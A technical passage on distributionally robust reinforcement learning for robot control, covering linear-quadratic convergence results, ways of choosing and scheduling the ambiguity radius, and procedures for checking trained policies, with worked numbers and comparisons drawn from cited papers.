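In practice, the smaller set made training more stable. Robust training with a belief over individual tasks was very unstable on HalfCheetah and on LunarLander, where an engine could have its left and right controls swapped, while the group version learned well on both. The group version was also more robust to noisy beliefs on HalfCheetah and in a football simulator, but the LunarLander results varied too much between runs for a clear ranking. On HalfCheetah, robustness improved up to a radius of 0.2, but at 0.25 and above,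 training tended to become unstable.

### What linear-quadratic control can prove

Linear systems with quadratic costs allow proofs about a parameter that every state shares. The state x follows

$$x_{t+1}=Ax_t+Bu_t+w_t$$

where u is the control input and w is noise. The cost at each step is a quadratic function of x and u, and the controller has the form u = −Kx. The matrices A and B take the place of ξ. One draw of them lasts for the whole run, so the problem is not rectangular. Domain randomization looks for the K with the lowest average cost over the draws.

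This cost is not convex in K, and gradient descent could in principle stop at a poor controller. Nguyen-Le and Matni (2026), in *On Globally Optimal Stochastic Policy Gradient Methods for Domain Randomized LQR Synthesis*, prove that under certain conditions it doesn't. The key step is an inequality called gradient dominance:

$$J(K)-J(K^*)\;\le\;4\,\lVert\nabla J(K)\rVert^2$$

where J is the average cost and K* the best controller. If the gradient is zero, the controller is optimal. Starting from a suitable controller that stabilizes every possible system, gradient descent with newly sampled systems at each step gets within any chosen distance of the lowest cost, with high probability, if the samples are large enough.

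The inequality holds only near the optimum and only when the possible systems are almost identical. The distance between any two pairs (A, B) must be less than

$$\frac{1}{50000\,\max(\lVert\bar\theta\rVert,1)\,J^6}$$

where $\lVert\bar\theta\rVert$ is the size of the largest pair and J here is the best achievable cost for a single system. Under the assumptions of the proof, a system with four state variables, such as a cart and pole, has a cost of at least 4, so the limit is below 0.000000005. Nguyen-Le and Matni call such conditions "very restrictive". Their own test used pole lengths from 0.2 to 0.8 m. There, drawing eight new systems at each step gave lower and more consistent costs than keeping the same eight throughout, for 22% more computing time. That is useful practical advice, but the theorem does not explain it.

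Pasdar and Adib Yaghmaie (2026), in *Policy Iteration for Domain Randomized Linear Quadratic Systems*, work with a fixed sample of systems. Their method evaluates the current controller K on each system, solves one equation for an improved controller, and moves only part of the way towards it so that every sampled system stays stable. They prove that the average cost falls at each iteration and that the iterates approach stationary points. They assume gradient dominance to show convergence to the global optimum at a steady rate.

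Both results concern the plain average, which is radius zero. Several linear-quadratic results do cover a positive radius, but they put the ball around the distribution of the noise w:

- *Optimality of Linear Policies in Distributionally Robust Linear Quadratic Control* (2025) proves that linear policies remain optimal for several kinds of ambiguity about the noise.
- *Policy Learning for Perturbance-wise Linear Quadratic Control Problem* (2025) proves that policy gradients converge globally under a Wasserstein penalty.
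- *The Price of Distributional Robustness in Linear Quadratic Control* (2026) bounds how far a policy's cost can rise within a Wasserstein ball, and gives a radius that contains the true noise distribution with high probability.

Noise is the easier case because, for a fixed K, the long-run cost is proportional to the noise covariance. In a system with one state variable, $x_{t+1}=ax_t+w_t$, the long-run variance of x is the variance of w divided by 1 − a². Doubling the noise variance doubles the variance of x, but so, nearly, does raising a from 0.9 to 0.95, and at a = 1 the variance of x becomes infinite. A ball over the matrices is harder to handle because the cost depends on them in this steep and uneven way.

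Part of the radius-zero theory does extend to a ball over the matrices, by a short argument. Let F(K) be the highest average cost over the distributions in a KL ball, let K* now minimize F, and let q be a worst distribution for K. Then F(K) equals $J_q(K)$, while F(K*) is at least $J_q(K^*)$, so

$$F(K)-F(K^*)\;\le\;J_q(K)-J_q(K^*)\;\le\;4\,\lVert\nabla J_q(K)\rVert^2$$

The last step is to show gradient dominance for q. It holds because Nguyen-Le and Matni's limit depends on the set of possible systems, not on their probabilities, and distributions in a KL ball add no new systems. So within the region where the inequality applies, a controller whose gradient is zero under a worst distribution is also optimal for the robust cost. This does not prove that a training algorithm will find such a controller, because the robust cost has kinks where several distributions tie for worst, and a program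 must estimate the worst one from samples. The result also requires the systems to be almost identical. It does not cover a Wasserstein ball that can move A and B outside the original set, where some systems may be unstable under every controller the engineer has considered.

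## Tuning the radius by performance and checking the policy

A confidence-based radius requires measurements from many robots or floors, which many engineers do not have. They can instead train at several radii and choose one based on how the resulting policies perform. The finished policy then needs a separate check, because the robust value reported during training can be too high or too low.

### A sweep over radii

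A sweep trains one policy at each of several radii, such as 0, 0.025, 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4. The engineer then freezes the policies and estimates the return J(ξ) of each on the same fresh sample of parameter values. For KL, chi-square and CVaR balls, these estimates give the robust value at every radius without further episodes, because only the weights on the sampled values change. A Wasserstein ball requires a new search around each sampled value for each policy.

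In the friction example, suppose a sweep finds the fast and careful controllers and a medium one, which returns 45, 80 and 90 at frictions 0.4, 0.7 and 1.0. Their robust values under a KL ball are as follows.

| Radius | Fast | Medium | Careful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 86 | 82.5 | 76.5 |
| 0.05 | 77.8 | 77.9 | 74.4 |
| 0.11 | 73.3 | 75.4 | 73.3 |
| 0.2 | 68.3 | 72.5 | 72.1 |
| 0.5 | 56.3 | 65.7 | 69.1 |

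The fast controller is best up to a radius of just under 0.05, the medium one from there to about 0.23, and the careful one beyond that. At 0.11, where the fast and careful controllers break even, the medium one beats both by two points. The radius at which two policies break even therefore matters only if training has not produced a third policy that does better there.

One way to choose the radius is to limit the loss in nominal return. An engineer who accepts a loss of up to 5% can use the medium controller, which loses 4.1%, but not the careful one, which loses 11%. The engineer can apply this rule without judging which radius is right. But the rule doesn't account for how much protection the controller gains in exchange for the loss, so the engineer should look at the whole curve before accepting that loss.

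Each policy needs testing at every radius, not only the one it was trained at. A policy trained at 0.2 should have the highest robust value at 0.2, and if another policy has a higher value there, the optimizer has failed. Several training runs per radius, for example five at each of six radii (30 in total), help separate such failures from ordinary variation between runs.

A larger radius does not necessarily make a policy more robust in practice. *Distributionally Robust Optimization for Sequential Decision Making* (2018) reports a sweep over Wasserstein radii with 2000 simulated experiments. The average cost on new data rose with the radius, but the standard deviation rose and fell with no clear trend.

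If the engineer has measured a population of floors, they can choose the radius by cross-validation instead of judging how much loss is acceptable. They hold out some of the floors, build p₀ from the rest, train a policy at each radius, and test each policy on the held-out floors. *Data-driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric* (Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn, 2015) recommends cross-validation or bootstrapping in practice, because the radius from its theoretical guarantee is too conservative.

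With few floors, cross-validation is too noisy to choose reliably between controllers with similar returns. The fast controller's average return is 3.5 points higher than the medium one's, but the standard error of that difference is 2.3 on 20 shared floors. Cross-validation also tests controllers only on floors from the same population, so it doesn't measure protection against a different population, such as a new customer's floors.

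### Starting from a required return

Many engineers find it easier to name a return than a radius. A warehouse operator may know that the robot pays for itself at an average return of 75 and have no idea what a KL divergence of 0.1 means. The problem can then run in reverse, by asking for the policy that keeps the required return under the largest shift:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\max\{\,r: V_r(\pi)\ge\tau\,\}$$

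Here τ is the required return. The sweep already contains the answer, which is the radius at which each curve falls to τ.

| Required return | Fast | Medium | Careful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 0.028 | 0.016 | never reached |
| 75 | 0.085 | 0.120 | 0.028 |
| 70 | 0.167 | 0.30 | 0.40 |

A different controller is best for each requirement. The careful controller has the highest worst-case return, but it is the worst choice for a requirement of 75 because its average return under p₀ is only 76.5, and a small shift away from p₀ is enough to lower that to 75.

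*Strengthened and Faster Linear Approximation to Joint Chance Constraints with Wasserstein Ambiguity* (2024) studies the same kind of problem for plans that must satisfy several constraints with high probability. It compares maximizing the radius under a limit on cost with fixing the radius and minimizing the probability of failure. Maximizing the radius was generally easier computationally and gave slightly more robust plans on new data.

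Robust satisficing is a closely related approach that considers all shifts instead of stopping at one radius. Long, Sim and Zhou (2023), in *Robust Satisficing*, developed it for planning problems such as choosing a portfolio. In terms of returns, it looks for the policy with the smallest number k such that

$$\mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim q}\big[J(\pi,\xi)\big]\;\ge\;\tau-k\,D(q,p_0)\quad\text{for every distribution } q$$

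The number k is the fragility, the largest shortfall per unit of shift. With the KL divergence, the minimum of the sum of the left-hand side and k times the divergence is $-k\log\mathbb{E}_{p_0}[e^{-J/k}]$. This minimum rises with k, so a program can use bisection to find the fragility, which is the k at which the minimum equals τ. *From Optimization to Satisficing* (2026) similarly proves that, for a seller who must set prices without knowing the distribution of buyers' valuations, the optimal fragility is the one at which the penalized revenue equals the target.

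At a target of 75, the fast controller has a fragility of 38, the medium one 18.6 and the careful one 15.2. Satisficing selects the careful controller because it has the lowest fragility, although the medium one keeps a return of 75 under a much larger shift. On a plot of robust value against radius, the fragility k is the steepness of the gentlest line that starts at 75 and never rises above the policy's curve. The careful controller's k is low because its curve drops below 75 early but never far below it. The engineer should maximize the radius at which the return still meets the target if any miss is a breach of contract, but fragility is the better measure if small misses do little harm and large ones do a lot.

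*Robust Satisficing MDPs* (Ruan, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) gives a version for reinforcement learning problems with finitely many states and actions and uncertain next-state probabilities. It solves for how often the policy takes each action in each state. These frequencies have to balance, since the robot leaves each state as often as it enters it, after allowing for discounting and the starting state. A wrong transition model upsets the balance. The method minimizes the imbalance per unit of model error while requiring the return under the estimated model to reach τ. It therefore limits the effect of model error on the return only indirectly, through the imbalance.

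The usable targets range from zero to the best return under the estimated model. At the top of this range, the method gives the ordinary optimal policy, and above the range there is no solution. Ruan and colleagues tested the method on river swim, a small standard problem about swimming against a current. They trained with the true transition probabilities, then tested each policy under 1000 altered versions of them. The last column below is the predicted return plus their median difference.

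| Method | Setting | Predicted return | Median return in tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | none | 58.6 | 54.2 |
| Satisficing | target at 90% of the best | 52.7 | 53.6 |
| Satisficing | target at 50% | 29.3 | 52.9 |
| Robust | radius 0.3 | 38.6 | 54.2 |
| Robust | radius 1.5 | 11.3 | 54.3 |

Ruan and colleagues present the satisficing predictions as more accurate, which is true at the 90% target. But every policy earned almost the same return in the tests, so the better predictions did not come with noticeably better performance. A worst-case value is also meant to be lower than the typical return, so the gap between them does not show that the robust method failed.

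A second experiment, in which the methods had to estimate the transitions from a few samples, gives better evidence for satisficing. With the two best settings of each method, chosen by cross-validation, satisficing had higher returns in most cases, both on average and at the lower percentiles. *Robust Conic Satisficing* (2021) cites similar results outside reinforcement learning, again with cross-validated targets and radii. None of these results involved a neural-network policy or a physics simulator, and Ruan and colleagues leave continuous states and actions to future work.

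### Raising the radius during training

A large radius can prevent an untrained policy from learning anything because the worst case is too hard. *Distributionally Robust Self Paced Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* (Satheesh, Powell and Aggarwal, 2025) addresses this with DR-SPCRL, which starts with a small radius and increases it as the policy improves. The dual variable determines how fast the radius increases.

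The method depends on the slope of the robust value with respect to the radius r. In the dual formula for a KL ball, the robust value is the maximum over β of an expression that contains r only in the term −βr. If r grows by a small amount δ while β stays at its best value, the expression falls by βδ. Adjusting β recovers only an amount proportional to δ², because the expression is flat in β at its maximum. The slope is therefore −β, which is an instance of the envelope theorem from economics. For the fast controller, β is 89 at a radius of 0.05 and 64 at 0.11, so the robust value should fall by between 3.8 and 5.3 points over that interval, and it falls by 4.5.

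DR-SPCRL puts its KL ball around the distribution of the next state for every state and action, so an increase in the radius lowers the value at every time step. Adding up these losses gives

$$\frac{\partial V}{\partial r}=-\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\bar\beta$$

where $\bar\beta$ is the average dual variable over the states and actions that the policy visits in the worst case. With γ = 0.99, the factor in front is 99.

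The schedule tries to keep the robust value high while bringing the radius close to a final value. It maximizes $V_r(\pi)-\alpha(r-r_{\text{final}})^2$ over r, where α sets how strongly the final radius attracts. Small steps up the slope of this objective give the update

$$r_{t+1}=r_t-\eta\left(\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\bar\beta+2\alpha\,(r_t-r_{\text{final}})\right)$$

with step size η. A second neural network estimates β for each state and action, and the program averages its output over recorded experience. A policy that would lose a lot from a larger radius has a large $\bar\beta$, which slows the increase or reverses it.

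The radius stops changing when the two terms cancel, at a distance of

$$r_{\text{final}}-r=\frac{\gamma\,\bar\beta}{2\alpha(1-\gamma)}$$

from the goal. With γ = 0.99, $\bar\beta$ = 0.5 and α = 50, the radius settles 0.495 short. A final radius of 1 would then mean training at about 0.5. Satheesh and colleagues prove a convergence theorem whose error bound includes this gap, and the gap does not shrink with longer training. An engineer who uses the method should therefore record the radius that training actually reached. Someone must also still choose the final radius, which Satheesh and colleagues set to 1 in all their experiments.

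The experiments used three standard algorithms to train policies for Hopper, HalfCheetah, Walker2D and Humanoid, a simulated two-legged figure with arms. The tests added noise to the observations, replaced some actions with random ones, or multiplied each physical parameter by a random factor at the start of every episode. The last test is closest to uncertainty in ξ. The table shows average returns in that test, with factors between 0.7 and 1.3, for policies trained with soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm that favours varied actions.

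| Robot | Radius 0 | Fixed at 1 | Steady increase to 1 | DR-SPCRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 4615 | 4643 | 4614 | 5270 |
| Hopper | 904 | 804 | 868 | 1298 |
| Walker2D | 2219 | 1997 | 1741 | 3318 |
| Humanoid | 140 | 125 | 95 | 251 |

Satheesh and colleagues report that, over all algorithms and kinds of test, DR-SPCRL's returns were 24.1% higher than the second-best method's. DR-SPCRL came first or second in 154 of 180 comparisons, each averaged over five training runs. In one of the exceptions, a Hopper trained with DDPG, another of the three algorithms, at randomly drawn radii returned 920 under the 30% changes, compared with 832 for DR-SPCRL.

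The gains are large, but the experiments do not show how DR-SPCRL compares with training on varied physics, because the baseline called "Domain Randomization" draws a random radius and never changes a mass or a friction coefficient. A policy trained with DR-SPCRL can also be very fragile to the errors a simulator is likely to contain. With SAC, the Humanoid policy returned 5078 when a tenth of its actions were random, but only 259 when the robot's physical parameters changed by at most 10%.

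The source of the gains is also unclear. These robots move deterministically in the simulator, so each state and action leads to exactly one next state, and a KL ball has no alternative outcomes to reweight. An exact solution would set β to zero and reduce to ordinary training. Yet fixing the radius at 1 changed the results a great deal, which suggests that the network's estimates of β stayed well above zero and acted as a penalty during learning. Satheesh and colleagues attribute part of the improvement to better exploration, which may be right, but better exploration is a different benefit from protection within a known radius.

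A gradual increase does not depend on these details and also applies to a ball around p₀, where the slope is −β. Lee advises advancing any such schedule slowly enough that the policy keeps receiving a useful learning signal, and keeping some of the earlier, easier cases in training so that the policy does not forget them.

### Choosing among radii on the real robot

Another option is to choose the radius after the robot is deployed. For this, DiAMetR, the method of Ajay and colleagues, trains one policy for each of several radii. Each policy adapts to its task over a few episodes, which together form one meta-episode.

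At each radius, the policy trains against an adversary that generates tasks and is penalized for the reverse divergence KL(p₀‖q). The program raises the penalty when the divergence exceeds the radius and lowers it otherwise, so each policy has a definite radius. To generate tasks outside the training range, the adversary works in a learned latent space, where the radius has no physical units.

At deployment the program uses Thompson sampling, a standard method for choosing among options with unknown average rewards. The program keeps a probability distribution for each policy's average return. Before each meta-episode it draws one value from each distribution, runs the policy with the highest draw, and updates that policy's distribution with the result. The draws vary widely at first, so the program tries every policy, but as evidence accumulates it runs the best one almost every time.

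Ajay and colleagues also calculate what a wrong radius costs in a simplified search problem. A robot must find an unknown goal, and its regret is the expected number of attempts, which is one divided by the probability of visiting the goal in one attempt. There are n₀ usual goals and n₁ unusual ones. Let u₁ be the largest share of unusual goals within the true shift, and u₂ the share for which training prepared. If both shares are at most n₁/(n₀ + n₁), the excess regret in the worst case is at least

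$$\Big(c+\frac1c-2\Big)\sqrt{u_1(1-u_1)\,n_0n_1},\qquad c=\sqrt{\frac{1/u_2-1}{1/u_1-1}}$$

This is zero when u₂ = u₁ and grows as the two move apart. With 50 goals of each kind and a true share of 20%, the best policy needs 90 attempts on average. A policy prepared for 5% needs about 13 more, and one prepared for 50% needs 10 more. A policy prepared for only 0.1% needs 277 more, because it almost never looks where the unusual goals are. In this model, a radius that is much too small does far more harm than one that is too large.

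For small shares, the loss depends on the ratio between the trained radius and the true one, which is a good reason to space the radii in a sweep by a constant factor. If each radius is twice the one before, some trained radius is within a factor of √2 of any true radius in the range covered. However, the model describes a search task, and the loss for a robot that falls on slippery floors may depend on the radii very differently.

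The main experiments used four simulated tasks in which a four-legged robot walked to a target, an arm located an object, an arm pushed a block, and a point moved through wind. The first three varied the goal, and only the wind task varied the dynamics, with wind speeds up to 0.05 in training and up to 0.09 in testing. DiAMetR matched or outperformed three other adaptive methods, which could also fine-tune on the same number of trials, in all four tasks. Its lead grew as the test conditions moved further from training. Choosing the radius by trial usually did better than fixing a middle one in advance, and always using the largest radius lowered performance when the shift was small.

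The wind result provides little evidence about mass or friction, because the learned model assumes that tasks differ by an amount added to the next state. That holds for wind acting on a simple point but not for a change in mass. A further test weakens the case for trying several policies. When the walking robot was rewarded at every step based on its distance to the target, instead of only on arrival, a single middle radius did as well as choosing by trial.

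Ajay and colleagues allowed 250 meta-episodes for the choice. For the walking robot, each consists of two episodes, for a total of 500 attempts. If a physical robot needed a minute for each attempt and reset, this would take more than eight hours. A fleet of a thousand robots that can share results could easily make that many attempts. The number needed depends on how much the returns vary. Separating the fast controller's average of 86 from the careful one's 76.5 by two standard errors requires testing each on about 27 floors.

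The trials are unsafe if a failure can injure someone or break the robot, because the program can identify a policy that makes the robot fall only by letting it fall. Early trials include the small-radius policies, which are the most likely to fail under a large shift. Thompson sampling also favors the highest average return, so it may settle on a policy that fails badly once in 500 attempts before any trial shows that failure. Engineers can run the trials with the robot on a tether or over a padded floor, but measuring the friction directly is often quicker.

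### Checking the finished policy

The robust value reported during training is unreliable because the policy was trained on the same samples and against the same adversary. *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) calls the resulting error simulation optimization bias. A policy optimized on n sampled parameter values partly fits the peculiarities of that sample, so its average return on those values overestimates its true performance.

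The bias returns when an engineer picks the best policy from a sweep. If six policies are equally good and each estimate has an independent error of 1.1 points, the highest estimate is 1.4 points too high on average. The final check therefore needs a sample of ξ that was not used in training or in choosing the radius.

A sound check has six steps.

1. Freeze the policy's weights and use it exactly as it will run on the robot, including any randomness in its actions.
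2. Draw fresh parameter values from p₀ and run several episodes at each.
3. Solve the inner problem again with a different method from the one used in training.
4. Calculate an interval for the robust value.
5. Plot the robust value against the radius, from zero to well beyond the training radius.
6. Run the policy at parameter values measured on real hardware, first in the simulator and then on the machine.

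The third step is easiest for a KL ball, because we can bound the robust value from both sides. The average return under any distribution in the ball is an upper bound, and the dual formula gives a lower bound for any β. Suppose a learned adversary outputs 20% slippery, 30% medium and 50% grippy as the worst mix of floors for the fast controller at radius 0.11. The average return under that mix is 78, but the dual formula with β = 64 gives 73.3. The adversary found a loss of 8 points, while the true loss is 12.7, so the 78 makes the policy look safer than it is.

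For a Wasserstein ball, the second method can be a gradient search restarted from many points, or a random search if there are only a few parameters. If it finds a lower value, the engineer should report that value and keep searching until more effort no longer lowers it.

The confidence interval has to account for the weights. With 1000 fresh floors and accurate returns on each, the fast controller's average under p₀ has a standard error of 0.75. Its robust value at radius 0.11 has a larger standard error, 1.1, because the few slippery floors carry more weight. The 95% interval for the robust value is about 73.3 ± 2.1, or ± 6.7 with only 100 floors. Testing two policies on the same floors makes the comparison more precise. For the fast and careful controllers, it reduces the standard error of the difference from 1.1 to 0.8. Resampling the floors with replacement and repeating the whole calculation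 gives an interval without a formula, but it cannot account for conditions that the sample missed.

The plot can also be used to check the software, since the curve must be convex and, for a KL ball, its slope must equal −β at each point. It also shows how abruptly the policy's performance falls beyond the radius used in training. An engineer who trained at 0.1 can see whether the policy still meets its requirement at 0.15, which matters because the right radius was uncertain.

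Lee recommends testing the policy on the nominal settings together with held-out parameters, sensor conditions and delays. Settings measured on the hardware are the most informative of these. If the team has measured the friction of eight real floors, it can simulate the policy on each and compare the results with actual runs. If the real return is far below the simulated return at the same friction, this suggests that the simulator is missing something, which no choice of radius reliably corrects.

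Real tests should start with the conditions in which the simulator predicts the highest returns, and move towards the predicted worst cases only after the first results match its predictions. Even after 30 independent trials without a fall, the true probability of falling could still be almost 10%, at 95% confidence.

### Signs that something went wrong

Most failures of distributionally robust training leave traces in quantities that the program already computes.

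| Sign | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Timid motion at nominal settings, but a high robust value | Radius too large, or a ground metric that makes extreme values cheap to reach | Smaller radius, or a metric based on measurement errors |
| Low returns at every radius | Training never succeeded | Start from a nominal policy and raise the radius gradually |
| Worst parameters that no machine could have | Ball includes impossible combinations | Forbid those moves and model correlations |
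| Nearly all the weight on a few samples | Too few draws for the radius | More draws per update, or a smaller radius |
| Better returns under the sampler, worse ones under p₀ | Sampler stuck in one region | Stronger penalty, with some draws from p₀ in every batch |
| A second search finds a much lower robust value | Weak adversary in training | More search steps and more starting points |

The first two rows are easy to confuse because both policies do badly at nominal settings, but only a cautious policy overtakes the ordinary one as conditions get worse. Satheesh and colleagues trained one group of Hoppers with PPO at radius zero and another at a fixed radius of 1. With physical parameters changed by up to 10%, the first group returned 1083 and the second 529. With changes of up to 50%, they returned 416 and 267. The second group was still behind, so its policies were poor rather than too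 cautious, and reducing their caution would have been the wrong fix.

Impossible parameters are easy to miss because the program outputs only a return. Printing the ten most heavily weighted values of ξ after each training run takes a minute, and someone who knows the machine can usually spot an impossible combination at once, such as a 2 kg torso with the inertia of a 10 kg one.

The equivalent sample size, 1/Σwᵢ², is the number to monitor for concentrated weights. If a batch of 200 floors has an equivalent size of 5, each update depends on a handful of floors, and the policy will change direction as different ones appear in successive batches.

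A weak adversary is the most dangerous failure because it looks like success. Training is stable, the nominal return stays high, and the robust value hardly falls as the radius grows. To check for this, the engineer can freeze the policy and train a new adversary from scratch, with several times the original number of steps. The engineer can also run the same adversary against a policy known to be fragile, such as one trained at a single value of ξ. If the adversary cannot find a bad case for that policy either, its failure to find one for the robust policy is not evidence of robustness.
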